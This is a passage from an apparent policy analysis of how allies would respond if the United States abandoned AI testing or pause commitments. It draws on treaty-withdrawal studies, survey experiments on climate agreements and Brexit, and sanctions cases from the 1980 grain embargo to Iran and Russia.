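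One exit can make others much more likely and still usually have no follower, because withdrawal is so rare. The brief counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations. In a hypothetical organisation with 50 members, each member might have a 0.1% chance of leaving in a given year, and one exit might triple this to 0.3%. That is strong contagion, but it would lead to only about 0.15 further exits a year on average, so most exits would have no follower.

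The brief also makes an exception for economically or politically powerful states, whose exit makes others more likely to leave. An American reversal is such a case, so the reassuring average does not predict its effects well. Several exits close together may still have a common cause. For example, Canada and Iceland both left the International Whaling Commission in reaction to the ban on commercial whaling it agreed in 1982.

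The effects of a member's departure can take many years to appear, as they did at the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The United States, which provided a quarter of the budget, left in 1996, and UNIDO cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. Then Britain left in 2012, and eight more states followed over the next five years, including France and Denmark. A study that stopped after ten years would have recorded several of these governments as having stayed.

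States that leave often come back: 40% do in the 2024 study, and about half in the 2026 brief. But whether a partner should keep a testing institute open through an American absence also depends on how soon the United States is likely to return. The 2024 study lists six organisations that the United States rejoined, after absences of between five and 52 years, with a median of 14. Even among those six, these absences imply a chance of return of roughly 5% a year. In the worked example above, the partner kept its institute open only if that chance exceeded 1 in 7, or about 14%.

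More recent American absences have been shorter. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, in 2018 and rejoined in 2023, and its first exit from the Paris agreement lasted months. If AI policy follows this pattern, partners have more reason to wait for the United States to return, but they would also have to expect it to leave again. The United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO again at the end of December 2026.

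### How partners treat the state that left

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* tested Keohane's claim that breaking one agreement makes a government less trusted in others. It used the UN's register of treaties to study the 222 occasions between 1945 and 2010 when a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty on its own. For each exit, Schmidt counted how often the remaining members joined other treaties to which the leaver already belonged. He compared the change in this number after the exit with the change among similar states outside the abandoned treaty. If the two groups followed parallel trends before the exit, the difference between the two changes estimates the exit's effect.

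After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. For an average treaty with 25 members, that is 339 ratifications instead of 368, or about one fewer per member. States outside the treaty did not react, although they could see the exit too, which counts against the idea that leaving gives a state a general reputation for unreliability. Schmidt thinks members react because they experience the broken promise themselves and bear its consequences. Members' cooperation with the departing state did not generally decline before the exit, so an already deteriorating relationship is a less likely explanation.

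The effect was larger when a major power left. It also spread further into other subjects when the abandoned treaty concerned economics or security, where exit harms the other members directly. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The register omits states that stop complying without formally leaving, as the United States probably would if it reversed its policy on AI testing.

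Schmidt's main case, France's partial withdrawal from NATO in 1966, suggests that allies' anger at a withdrawal can fade. American and West German officials wanted to punish France in later negotiations, and NATO members joined fewer treaties with it. By 1972 their cooperation with France had returned to its earlier level. In the meantime, some members had made progress on other issues without France, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

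The study measures how partners treat a member that leaves, and provides little evidence on whether they keep their own commitments. The later *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (Schmidt 2024) argues that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the abandoned treaty so that cooperation can continue, but makes talks with the departing member on other subjects harder. Losing about one ratification per partner over seven years is probably not enough to deter Washington from a reversal. A partner should therefore not count on fear of lost cooperation to keep the United States in an AI agreement.

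### Which institutions a leader leaves

All of these studies observe institutions that some state chose to leave, and states do not make that choice at random. If leading states abandon institutions that are already failing, the studies will overstate the harm that exit does. Heinkelmann-Wild acknowledged this problem in 2021 and planned further tests for it.

The bias could also run the other way. The 2025 article found that the United States leaves most often where it has least control. It withdrew from 24% of the organisations that decide by majority vote, compared with 15% of those with weighted votes and 13% of those that require unanimity. The corresponding figures for agreements were 58%, 29% and 48%, although only seven agreements had weighted votes. Institutions that the United States cannot control may depend on it less, so they may survive its exit better than most. Their record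 would then make the prospects of an American-led AI coalition look too good.

A leading state's control over an institution also affects how it reverses policy. According to Heinkelmann-Wild, a dominant state that can block decisions or put pressure on a secretariat tends to pursue its complaints from inside. The United States, for example, stayed in the World Trade Organization and blocked the appointment of appeal judges. Washington's influence over American AI developers gives it a similar power to obstruct testing without leaving a coalition. Partners should perhaps worry less about a formal American exit than about the United States remaining in a coalition that no longer functions.

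Predicting when a reversal will come is harder. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that a state was more likely to violate a military alliance after a new leader came to power with a different base of domestic support. This applied mainly to non-democracies, and changes of leader in democracies had little effect.

American withdrawals fit that reassuring pattern poorly. ExitUS records 19 in Trump's first term, compared with 20 each in President Clinton's second and President George W. Bush's first. Heinkelmann-Wild links the high number under Clinton to a Republican Congress, so a partner that watches only the presidency may miss the risk. ExitUS may differ from the alliance study partly because it counts treaties that the Senate never approved, while a state cannot violate an alliance it never joined. Most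 AI commitments so far are weaker than a ratified alliance, so ExitUS is the more relevant record.

Threats to withdraw are also a poor signal that a state will leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that states carry out only about 10% of them. A partner that cut its testing budget whenever Washington threatened to leave would usually be acting too soon.

### What "resilient" hides: Kyoto and Paris

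The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. President Bush rejected it in 2001. Japan and Canada ratified it the following year, and Russia's ratification in 2004 brought it into force. More than 180 states eventually joined. Judged by participation alone, Kyoto is a strong counterexample to hegemonic stability theory, because partners accepted a costly commitment after the leader had refused it.

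Meeting the Kyoto Protocol's targets required much more of some countries than others. Russia had promised only to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that when Soviet industry collapsed, so its target required no sacrifice. Japan had promised a 6% cut. Its emissions stayed slightly above the 1990 level, and it met the target by counting the carbon its forests absorbed and buying credits abroad. Canada had also promised a 6% cut but let its emissions rise well above the limit, and in December 2011 it announced that it would leave. Its environment minister said that complying would cost about C$14 billion, and complained that the protocol did not cover the United States or China.

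Japan and Russia remained members but refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The European Union accepted them, having already written similar cuts into law. So the members that continued were mostly those whose domestic policy already supported such cuts. A ten-year study period starting with the American rejection in 2001 would only just include Canada's announcement and would miss the whole second period.

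This sequence fits the earlier account of running costs. Governments could ratify in 2002 and postpone most of the expense, and some left or declined to renew when it came due. The sequence does not prove that they did so because the United States was absent. Canada's oil industry was growing, and its government might have abandoned the target even if the United States had taken part. But the absence of Canada's largest trading partner made the target more expensive for Canadian firms and gave ministers a respectable reason to leave.

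The Paris agreement of 2015 looks more resilient. No other member left during the first Trump administration. Heinkelmann-Wild recounts that the EU raised its own target, worked with China and used its economic weight to keep Brazil in the agreement when President Bolsonaro threatened to follow Trump. This is good evidence that a group of other powers can take over political leadership, but weaker evidence that they will bear heavy burdens, because each member of Paris chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States also left gaps in climate funding that remained partly unfilled after President Biden rejoined.

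The second American exit from the Paris Agreement began in January 2025, three weeks before members' new targets were due. Nearly all members missed the deadline, but the exit can hardly explain this, since preparing a target takes many months and members had been late before. A government that submits a weak or late target remains a full member of Paris. An AI agreement under which each state chose its own testing programme would be more like Paris, while a pause on AI development would be more like Kyoto, which set fixed limits.

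### The withdrawals of January 2026

The January 2026 memorandum on 66 bodies is the largest test of these findings, but the results will take years to appear. The number 66 overstates the scale of the withdrawal. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list. About half of the entries are UN bodies. Some, such as the UN University, do not have states as members, so there is no membership to give up. According to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, about two-thirds of the 66 do not appear in a comprehensive list of international organisations that the United States funded in 2023, though it may have funded some of them through a parent body.

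The administration's withdrawals fit the earlier pattern. It stayed in bodies where the United States has a veto or the largest vote, and mostly left those where it had less influence. Many of the bodies it left could continue without much American money, so a high survival rate among them would be weak evidence that an AI coalition dependent on American models and chips would survive a US withdrawal.

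IDDRI, a French policy institute, estimates that the secretariat of the UN climate convention and the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, could lose around 22% of their budgets. Whether other members replace that money will show their commitment better than whether they stay.

IDDRI also calculates that all the withdrawals announced between January 2025 and January 2026 account for only 4% of what the United States gave to international organisations in 2023. Over the same period, the United States has been cutting its contributions to organisations it has not left, and its total for 2026 could be a quarter of the 2024 figure. Most of the money that partners would have to replace is therefore missing from organisations the United States still belongs to.

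## Surveys and experiments on reactions to a withdrawal

An elected government that keeps a commitment after the United States withdraws has to defend the expense to its voters. If voters take the withdrawal as a sign that the commitment was never worthwhile, the government may drop it even though its costs and benefits have not changed. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in public opinion on climate agreements and the European Union (EU), so applying their results to AI requires some inference.

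### Opinion after the American exit from Paris

The political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate surveyed Americans in early January 2025, just before President Trump's second inauguration. They describe the results in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026). Each respondent read an expert projection that the United States would probably leave the Paris Agreement, that it would probably stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. Those told it would probably leave supported the agreement less, and the effect was strongest among Republicans. After Trump announced the exit on 20 January, the researchers surveyed some of the same people again between 23 January and 27 February. Republican support was 9.3 percentage points lower than before the withdrawal.

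The January experiment is better evidence of cause, because participants were randomly assigned a projection to read. The 9.3-point fall comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other events in the administration's first weeks may have contributed to it. However, Republican support also dipped when Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Despite Trump Withdrawal, Americans Back Paris Climate Agreement*. The Council also found that half of Republicans still wanted to stay in the agreement, and that support among all Americans had not changed since 2023, when it was 68%.

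The results from Argentina are more relevant to America's partners. Some respondents there read that Argentina might leave the agreement, others read about the American exit, and a third group read only background information. Reading about a possible Argentine exit reduced support for the agreement and, to a lesser extent, concern about climate change. It also reduced support for international law and some other institutions, mainly those dealing with human rights and security. Reading about the American exit slightly weakened climate attitudes but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement.

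Argentine voters seemed likelier than most to follow Trump, since their president, Javier Milei, is his ally. But Argentina is only one country, and the published summary gives no sample sizes, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Walter (2019) notes in *The Mass Politics of International Disintegration* that the popular appetite for leaving the Paris Agreement did not spread to other countries after the first American withdrawal either. Europeans' support for European integration even rose markedly after Trump's election in 2016.

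Voters seem to pay more attention to their own government's position than to Washington's. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reports that Americans supported emissions controls much more strongly in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its targets are voluntary. A partner government that continued to defend its AI testing institute after an American exit could therefore probably keep its supporters' backing. Hinting that it might close the institute could create the opposition it feared.

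### How the leaver fares

An exit can also influence foreign voters by showing them how a country fares after leaving. Walter (2020), in *Brexit domino?*, argues that voters can normally only guess how their own country would do outside an institution, so they become more willing to leave if another member leaves and prospers, and less willing if it struggles. Walter surveyed 58,959 people in the 27 remaining EU countries in six waves between July 2017 and December 2019. The surveys asked whether Brexit would make Britain better or worse off within five years, and how respondents would vote in a referendum on their own country's membership. About a quarter said they would vote to leave.

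After Britain failed to leave on schedule in March 2019, respondents grew more pessimistic about its prospects and less supportive of their own country leaving the EU. Support for leaving recovered somewhat once Boris Johnson had secured a deal. On a four-point scale of support for leaving, people who thought Brexit would make Britain much better off scored about 0.5 higher than those who expected no difference, while people who thought it would make Britain much worse off scored about 0.3 lower. These figures allow for respondents' general opinion of the EU, but some people may still have been optimistic about Britain because they wanted their own country to leave.

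Walter's Swiss results are less open to that objection because Swiss politics did not determine when Britain ran into difficulties leaving the EU. She surveyed 2,241 Swiss voters around the missed Brexit deadline of March 2019, when Switzerland was about to hold referendums that affected its own relations with the EU. Voters became significantly more willing to cooperate with the EU after watching Britain's difficulties.

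Brexit's deterrent effect on other countries may fade over time. In an experiment across all the member states, *The Brexit deterrent?* (2022) found that information about Brexit's economic harm had no significant effect, while good news about British sovereignty made people more optimistic about leaving. Perhaps most respondents had already heard about the economic harm. *The reverberations of British Brexit politics abroad* (Malet and Walter, 2023) describes the findings of the wider literature as mixed.

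Britain struggled partly because the EU refused many of its demands. Walter says the remaining members faced an "accommodation dilemma" because generous terms would preserve trade but tempt others to leave, and harsh terms would discourage imitation but hurt everyone. The EU could be harsh because it was much larger than Britain. America's partners in an AI coalition lack that size advantage and could not easily make a US exit look like a failure.

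The timing would also make an exit from a pause agreement look attractive. New products and investment would appear in the United States within months, while any harm from unsafe AI might take years to appear or be hard to trace to the exit. Voters in countries that were still pausing would see the United States doing well, unless it suffered a serious accident. An exit from joint testing would probably have little effect on voters either way, because few of them follow the work of testing institutes. In Walter's data, changes in the value of the pound, her measure of how well Brexit was going, affected expectations for Britain only among people who were following news about Brexit.

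### Whether people match what others do

Voters who do not want to imitate the leaving state may still resent paying for a shared goal when that state does not. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, ran a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between hypothetical climate agreements whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Respondents preferred agreements that included more countries.

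A simpler experiment produced a similar result. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a domestic carbon tax. Approval was 53% if their country acted alone and 59% if other major economies introduced a tax too.

Other surveys suggest that most people's support for climate action does not depend on what other countries do. Tingley and Tomz's *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2013) analysed two polls. In the first, conducted in the United States and 12 European countries, 79% of respondents wanted their country to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less. In the second, conducted in 16 countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, 8% only if they did, and 3% only if they did not.

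Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans how their country should respond to changes in other countries' use of fossil fuels. On a scale where 100 meant a large American cut and −100 a large increase, the average answer was 53 if other countries changed nothing. It rose to 64 if they made small cuts and to more than 70 if they made large ones, but it did not fall if they burned more. About 7% of respondents wanted the United States to do less in response to a small foreign increase, and about 9% wanted it to do more.

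These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies asked different questions. A conjoint experiment measures which of two agreements people prefer. Someone who rates a broad agreement nine out of ten and a narrow one seven will always choose the broad one, but may still want to keep the narrow one if it is all that remains. Tingley and Tomz's polls asked about that second choice. They also framed the question as a matter of principle, which may have led some people to give the answer that sounded more responsible.

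In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer used both approaches with about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. Respondents had strong preferences about what other countries should contribute, but news that others were failing to contribute was unlikely to undermine their support for the agreement. We would expect this result if question design explains much of the disagreement.

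The effects are also similar in size, at 5 percentage points in the 16-country poll and 6 in the carbon tax experiment. In the poll, 94% would support action if the others agreed (the 86% plus the 8%) and 89% if they did not (the 86% plus the 3%). A drop of this size hardly matters to a policy that nine in ten voters support, but it could push support for a carbon tax below half. A pause on AI development would impose visible losses on companies and workers, so support for it would probably be closer to support for the tax.

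Bechtel and colleagues also varied what respondents read about the tax's effectiveness. When respondents read that experts expected the tax to prevent most of the damage from climate change, other countries' participation raised approval from 57% to 62%. When they read that experts expected it to prevent only a little, participation made almost no difference. A testing institute would keep much of its value after an American exit, so voters would still have a reason to support it. A pause would lose almost all of its value. The public's willingness to act alone on climate change is a poor guide to support for a pause in that case, because one country's emissions cuts still do some good.

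Respondents' own costs affected their support more than other countries' participation did. In a separate conjoint experiment by Bechtel and colleagues, raising the monthly cost to a French household from €28 to €113, with equivalent increases in the other countries, reduced support by 17 points. A threat by Washington to impose tariffs on partners that kept their commitments could therefore reduce public support more than the exit itself.

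Experiments with real contributions are also a reason for some caution about the polls, in which respondents give up nothing by saying that their country should act alone. Cherry, McEvoy and Sælen note that in laboratory and field experiments most people make their own contributions depend on what others give.

Voters may prefer to punish a country that withdraws rather than copy it. Tingley and Tomz asked Americans how the United States should respond to a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more. Only 3% wanted the United States to burn more itself, but 37% wanted to cut off trade with that country, rising to 51% if the promise had been in a treaty. Voters in partner countries might therefore be angrier if the United States left a formal AI treaty than if it abandoned a joint declaration. But these respondents were citizens of the strongest economy judging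 an unnamed country. Voters in Britain or South Korea would have much more to lose from a trade war with the United States.

### Whether a reputation belongs to the leader or the country

After an exit, partners also have to decide how far to trust the next American government. They can wait for a successor if they blame the president personally, but if they blame the country, they will trust a new president's promises less too.

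In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Renshon, Dafoe and Huth presented 1,804 Americans with an invented territorial dispute involving Country A. Some were told that Country A had stood firm in earlier crises and others that it had backed down, under either its current leader or a previous one. Respondents then estimated the chance that it would stand firm this time. The average estimate was 80% if it had stood firm before and 35% if it had backed down.

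Much of this reputation survived a change of leader. When respondents read that A's leader had complete control of foreign policy, A's past behaviour changed their estimate by 51 points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points, a little over half as much, if a new one had taken over. The part of the effect tied to the individual leader was larger when the leader had more control, at 24 points with complete control and 16 with very little. In a more realistic scenario about the United States and Iran, this part was smaller, at 11 points with high control and 5 with low.

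In the earlier worked example, partners would join only if they saw at least a 0.4 chance that the leader would stay. Suppose that they put this chance at 0.7 before an American reversal and 0.2 after it. If they blame only the president, their estimate returns to 0.7 under a new one. If 55% of the damage stays with the country, it recovers only to about 0.43. That is just enough for them to join, unless they also expect a penalty, which raised the threshold to 0.54 in the example.

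Renshon and colleagues' theory suggests that partners should blame the president more for some reversals than for others. A president can ask developers to withhold models from foreign testers without consulting Congress, so partners can reasonably hope that a successor will act differently. If Congress repealed a law that supported testing, the country's own reputation would suffer more. Repeated reversals under different presidents should have a similar effect, because partners learn that any American promise may last only until the next election.

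The experiment tested whether observers expect a country to stand firm in a crisis, and a reputation for keeping promises may work differently. Scholars also disagree about how much a reputation belongs to individual leaders rather than their countries. Danielle Lupton's book *Reputation for Resolve* emphasizes leaders. France's recovery in Schmidt's treaty data was complete three years after President de Gaulle left office, which fits Lupton's view but could also reflect the passage of time.

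### From public opinion to cabinet decisions

Governments have often not acted on climate change alone even when most of their public wanted them to. In the 16-country poll, 77% of Japanese and 67% of Russian respondents wanted their country to act on climate change whatever other countries did, but both governments soon refused new targets under the Kyoto Protocol. Tingley and Tomz suggest that interest groups may block what the public wants, or that leaders may hold back to win concessions from other countries. Leaders do have some reason to listen to the public, since Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) found that international climate commitments can affect how people vote.

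A cabinet deciding whether to keep an AI commitment would also know things that survey respondents do not, such as what its security services learn from early access to American models. It might face private threats from Washington, which none of the experiments described here included. Few voters would notice a cut to a testing institute's budget, so the finance ministry could make one without much regard for public opinion. A pause would be harder to keep out of public debate, because the companies losing money would campaign against it.

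A more relevant experiment would ask people in Britain, South Korea or Taiwan to choose between AI agreements with and without the United States, varying the cost to their own country and the threat of American tariffs. It could show which commitments voters would tolerate. Finding out which ones governments will pay for under pressure requires cases in which the United States changed course and its allies had money at stake.

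## Sanctions coalitions: grain, the Soviet gas pipeline, Iran and Russia

Economic sanctions are a good source of such cases, because a country that joins them gives up trade. This loss recurs every year, so sanctions are more like a pause on AI development than a testing institute. The United States has also changed its sanctions policy several times while its allies had contracts and money at stake.

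### Why sanctions coalitions erode

Several statistical studies had found that sanctions work no better, or even worse, when more countries join, contrary to what governments usually assume. Drezner (2000) tried to explain this finding in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*. He used a catalogue of sanctions from 1914 to 1990 and excluded cases that ended in military force from some tests. In 61 of the 110 cases in his main data, the organiser won no cooperation from other states, and in only 10 did it win significant cooperation. Those 10 coalitions accounted for 56% of the target's trade on average, against 18% when the organiser acted alone.

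Drezner borrowed Fearon's distinction between bargaining and enforcement, and found no significant evidence for two ways in which bargaining might be the problem. One was that large coalitions form mainly over disputes in which neither side will give way, such as those about territory. The other was that allies can agree only on a matter of principle, which leaves them no room to compromise with the target.

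The enforcement explanation fit the evidence better. More cooperation went with larger concessions from the target when an international organisation had called for the sanctions or enforced them, and with smaller concessions when none had. Drezner's explanation is that governments backslide. They join enthusiastically, but then domestic exporters complain and each government starts to suspect that the others will give in first. A target that expects this waits rather than conceding. An organisation can compensate wavering members, reassure each of them that the others are holding firm, and give ministers an answer to critics at home. Smuggling by private traders seems to matter less, because the economic damage to targets rose with cooperation whether or not an organisation was involved.

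These results show the harm of lacking an organisation much more clearly than the benefit of having one. Drezner's published coefficients imply that a broad coalition without an organisation wins far smaller concessions than a country acting alone. A broad coalition with an organisation wins larger concessions than a country acting alone, but the gain is only about a quarter the size of the shortfall without one. Organisations backed just 24 of the episodes, so both estimates are rough. Drezner also used the targets' refusal to give way to infer how many partners stopped taking part, rather than measuring it directly. Organisations may also tend to back sanctions their members already agree on, in which case that agreement might be holding the coalition together.

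Later research partly undermines the puzzle. Bapat and Morgan (2009), using a data set several times larger, found that multilateral sanctions succeed more often than unilateral ones on average. Bryan Early and Robert Spice looked more directly at whether members keep their promises, by examining which outside countries profited from trading with the target in 164 episodes from 1950 to 2002. Members of the EU and the Arab League largely refrained from such trade when their organisation had imposed sanctions, but UN sanctions had no such effect on UN members, as Early explains in *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound). Early and Spice think that small organisations can watch their members more closely and are more likely to agree to sanctions. If they are right, an AI coalition of ten governments with a small secretariat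 should hold together better than one based on a UN-wide resolution.

### What a leader pays to persuade others

A leader can also hold a coalition together by visibly accepting losses. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that the country organising sanctions usually wins support with threats or rewards on other issues, and that these work only if partners believe it will carry them out. A government that has publicly accepted heavy losses, or has taken its case to an international institution, would be embarrassed to back out. Political scientists call this embarrassment an audience cost. Across 99 cases since 1945, costly sanctions coincided with high levels of cooperation. Martin (1992) supports the same argument with four case studies, including the pipeline dispute described below.

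The correlation could arise because a grave crisis makes the leader willing to accept heavy losses and its allies willing to join, even if neither influences the other. Martin's estimates of how many countries would cooperate are also so imprecise that their ranges always include the possibility that only one country would. She also points out that the data leave out sanctions nobody managed to organise, a bias that also affects studies of treaties, so the remaining cases cannot show how much a leader is needed.

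Martin's argument still leads to a useful prediction for AI. A White House that asked its partners to limit their developers while American developers carried on would win little support, even if it promised rewards, much as happened in 1982.

### Grain and gas, 1980 to 1982

President Carter stopped about 17 million tonnes of planned grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, after it invaded Afghanistan. Eight days after the announcement, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community pledged to limit their own sales and not to exploit the American embargo. The pledge's only cost was the continuing loss of profit on grain they could have sold at any time, and no organisation backed it.

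The grain embargo began to fail within days. As Drezner recounts, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina's agriculture minister announced that it would not take part in the embargo. Argentina soon signed a five-year supply agreement. Australia and then Canada increased their sales, and in 1980 the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes. By then, American farmers were losing sales to an embargo that had very little effect. President Reagan, who had promised during his campaign to end the embargo, lifted it in April 1981.

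In this case the partners defected before the leader reversed its policy, and their defection helped to cause the reversal. By the time Washington gave up, its partners had already abandoned most of their restraint. Someone who looked only at the date of the American decision might wrongly conclude that the coalition collapsed because its leader left.

Eight months later, the United States asked its allies for a much larger sacrifice. West European companies had contracts to supply pipe, compressors and turbines for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that used American designs under licence, even if they had already signed contracts.

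The United States was asking European governments to give up jobs during a recession, a new source of gas and their companies' reputation for keeping contracts. Some of the turbines were already under construction. Meanwhile, the United States was selling grain to the Soviet Union again, and at the end of July Reagan offered to extend the two countries' grain agreement for another year. His officials argued that buying grain used up Soviet foreign currency, whereas exporting gas would earn more. This persuaded few European ministers. The United States had lifted the embargo that cost its own voters the most and wanted its allies to bear a costly one instead, which is nearly the opposite of what Martin recommends.

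None of the main European governments complied. France ordered companies on its territory, including a subsidiary of the American firm Dresser, to deliver the equipment. Britain used a 1980 law on foreign interference in trade to forbid four companies to obey the American ban. The United States retaliated by cutting off several European suppliers from American oil and gas technology, but the suppliers kept shipping equipment. In November Reagan lifted the sanctions in return for an allied agreement to study stricter rules on trade with the Soviet bloc, though France denied that it had agreed to anything.

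Drezner writes that the administration threatened its allies with a trade war, but the American threats lacked support at home. Martin notes that American firms lobbied heavily for weaker sanctions and that members of Congress introduced bills to end them. European governments could reasonably guess that Washington would not go much further.

### Iran after 2018

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment of uranium in exchange for sanctions relief. Its members were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, with the EU as coordinator. President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the limits. By November the United States had restored all the sanctions it had lifted under the deal.

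The other members stayed. Until the United States left, membership had required no sacrifice from the Europeans, because their side of the bargain was to allow trade with Iran, which benefited their own companies. After the American exit, Washington threatened to punish those companies for the trade their governments had promised to permit.

The threat worked through banks. American law already barred American firms from most business with Iran. Secondary sanctions also let the US Treasury cut a foreign bank off from the American banking system, or bar Americans from dealing with a foreign company. Most international payments in dollars pass through American banks, so a large European bank that lost this access could no longer serve many of its customers. Banks therefore refused to handle Iranian payments before Washington had punished anyone, and even exporters with no business in the United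 States could not get paid. Eric Lorber, in a debate on Cato Unbound, argued that since 2005 this dependence on American banks had let the United States isolate Iran without first building a coalition.

The French energy company Total had agreed in 2017 to help develop Iran's South Pars gas field. In May 2018 it announced that it would leave unless it received an American sanctions waiver. It explained that American banks were involved in more than 90% of its financing and that Americans held over 30% of its shares. It had spent less than €40 million on the project by then, so it had little to lose by leaving. The carmakers PSA and Renault and the shipping company Maersk also stopped or wound down their Iranian business. The European Commission wanted the European Investment Bank, which EU governments own, to lend in Iran. The bank's president refused to take an active role because the bank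 raised much of its money on international markets and could have lost access to them.

The EU responded in August 2018 by updating its blocking statute, a regulation it wrote in 1996 in response to American laws on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, stops European courts from enforcing American judgments under those sanctions, and lets companies sue for damages. In 1998 the Clinton administration waived penalties on Total for an earlier investment in the same gas field, so the statute's early reputation owed much to the American government's willingness to compromise.

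In 2018 Washington would not compromise, and the statute was a weak defence. It forbade companies to obey American sanctions, but a company could usually say that it was leaving Iran for commercial reasons. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about Telekom Deutschland, which had cancelled an Iranian bank's phone contracts. The court said that companies might have to prove that American sanctions were not their reason for ending a contract, but that national courts should also consider whether keeping it would expose them to disproportionate losses. Telekom Deutschland's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

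Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. EU imports from Iran, which had been mostly oil, fell from about €10 billion to less than €1 billion.

Britain, France and Germany also tried to bypass the banks by setting up INSTEX in January 2019, a company that would keep a ledger of trade in both directions. European importers of Iranian goods would pay European exporters to Iran, and an Iranian counterpart to INSTEX would match payments in the same way, so no money would have to cross the border. But the ledger could balance only if Iran sold something to Europe, and Europeans had stopped buying its oil. INSTEX also limited itself at first to food and medicine, which American sanctions largely exempted.

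INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020. In 2017, the EU and Iran had traded that much about every 13 minutes. Several other European states became shareholders, but the owners closed INSTEX in 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals.

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American exit and then abandoned them in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the agreed limit on its stock of enriched uranium and began enriching beyond the permitted 3.67%. It restarted enrichment at its underground Fordow site in November, and in January 2020 announced it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021, cut back inspections in February and reached 60% in April, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a provision of the deal to restore UN sanctions.

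Membership was a poor measure of the deal's resilience. Only one of seven states had left by 2019, but the promise that mattered most to Iran depended on private companies, and within months they had stopped keeping it. Chinese companies fit the same pattern. The state oil company CNPC, which has large international interests, took over Total's share of the gas project and then withdrew in 2019, while small private refineries with little business in dollars kept buying Iranian oil.

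### Russia in 2025 and 2026

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries, the EU and Australia agreed to cap the price of Russian oil at $60 a barrel. Their shipping and insurance companies could serve a cargo bound for a country outside the coalition only if the buyer paid no more than the cap. The coalition aimed to keep Russian oil on the market while reducing Russia's profit. In July 2025 the EU and Britain decided to lower the cap to $47.60, but the Trump administration declined to join them.

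They could act without Washington because they controlled most of the relevant industry. Insurers based largely in London and elsewhere in Europe cover most of the world's ocean shipping, and Greek companies own many of the tankers. Europe was therefore the leader on this measure, if the leading state is the one whose assets matter most. Russia's "shadow fleet" of old tankers without Western insurance limits the cap's effect, and would do so whatever the United States did.

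The United States then both tightened and eased its economic pressure over Russia. In August 2025 it put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, then removed the tariff about six months later. In October 2025 it imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, a week after Britain did. In mid-September 2026 Trump signed the Lindsey Graham Act, which threatens tariffs of up to 100% on the largest importers of Russian oil or gas, according to *Trump waives many Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they were to take effect* (Singh and Ward, 2026).

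Early in October, however, Trump announced an agreement with President Putin on sales of Russian diesel. The US Treasury licensed the trade until April 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (*Евросоюз в пику Дональду Трампу одобрил новый 22-й пакет антироссийских санкций*, 2026). The United States also extended a waiver for Lukoil until 2027, Euronews reported (*US extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil*, 2026). On 16 October, two days before the Graham Act's main measures were due to start, Trump waived most of them. The trade analyst Grozoubinski reviewed the law section by section and concluded that Trump had waived everything with a practical effect (*The Russian Sanctions Trump just Cancelled*, 2026). Members of both parties criticised the decision, Raufoglu reported (*Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect*).

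If an importer had paid to replace its Russian suppliers in September to avoid the tariff, that money would have been wasted by mid-October. The next time Washington threatens such a tariff, importers will have more reason to wait before switching suppliers. Pindyck's point about investment thus applies to threats as much as to promises.

The Europeans kept adding sanctions. On 12 October EU foreign ministers added about 1,600 people and organisations to their sanctions list, the largest single addition since the invasion, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026). The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the American waiver "regrettable". The Brussels Times' *EU condemns US waiver of Russia sanctions, warns of weakened global pressure* (2026) reports that she said the EU had adopted more than 30 rounds of sanctions in 17 months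 and would lift none until Ukraine had a just peace.

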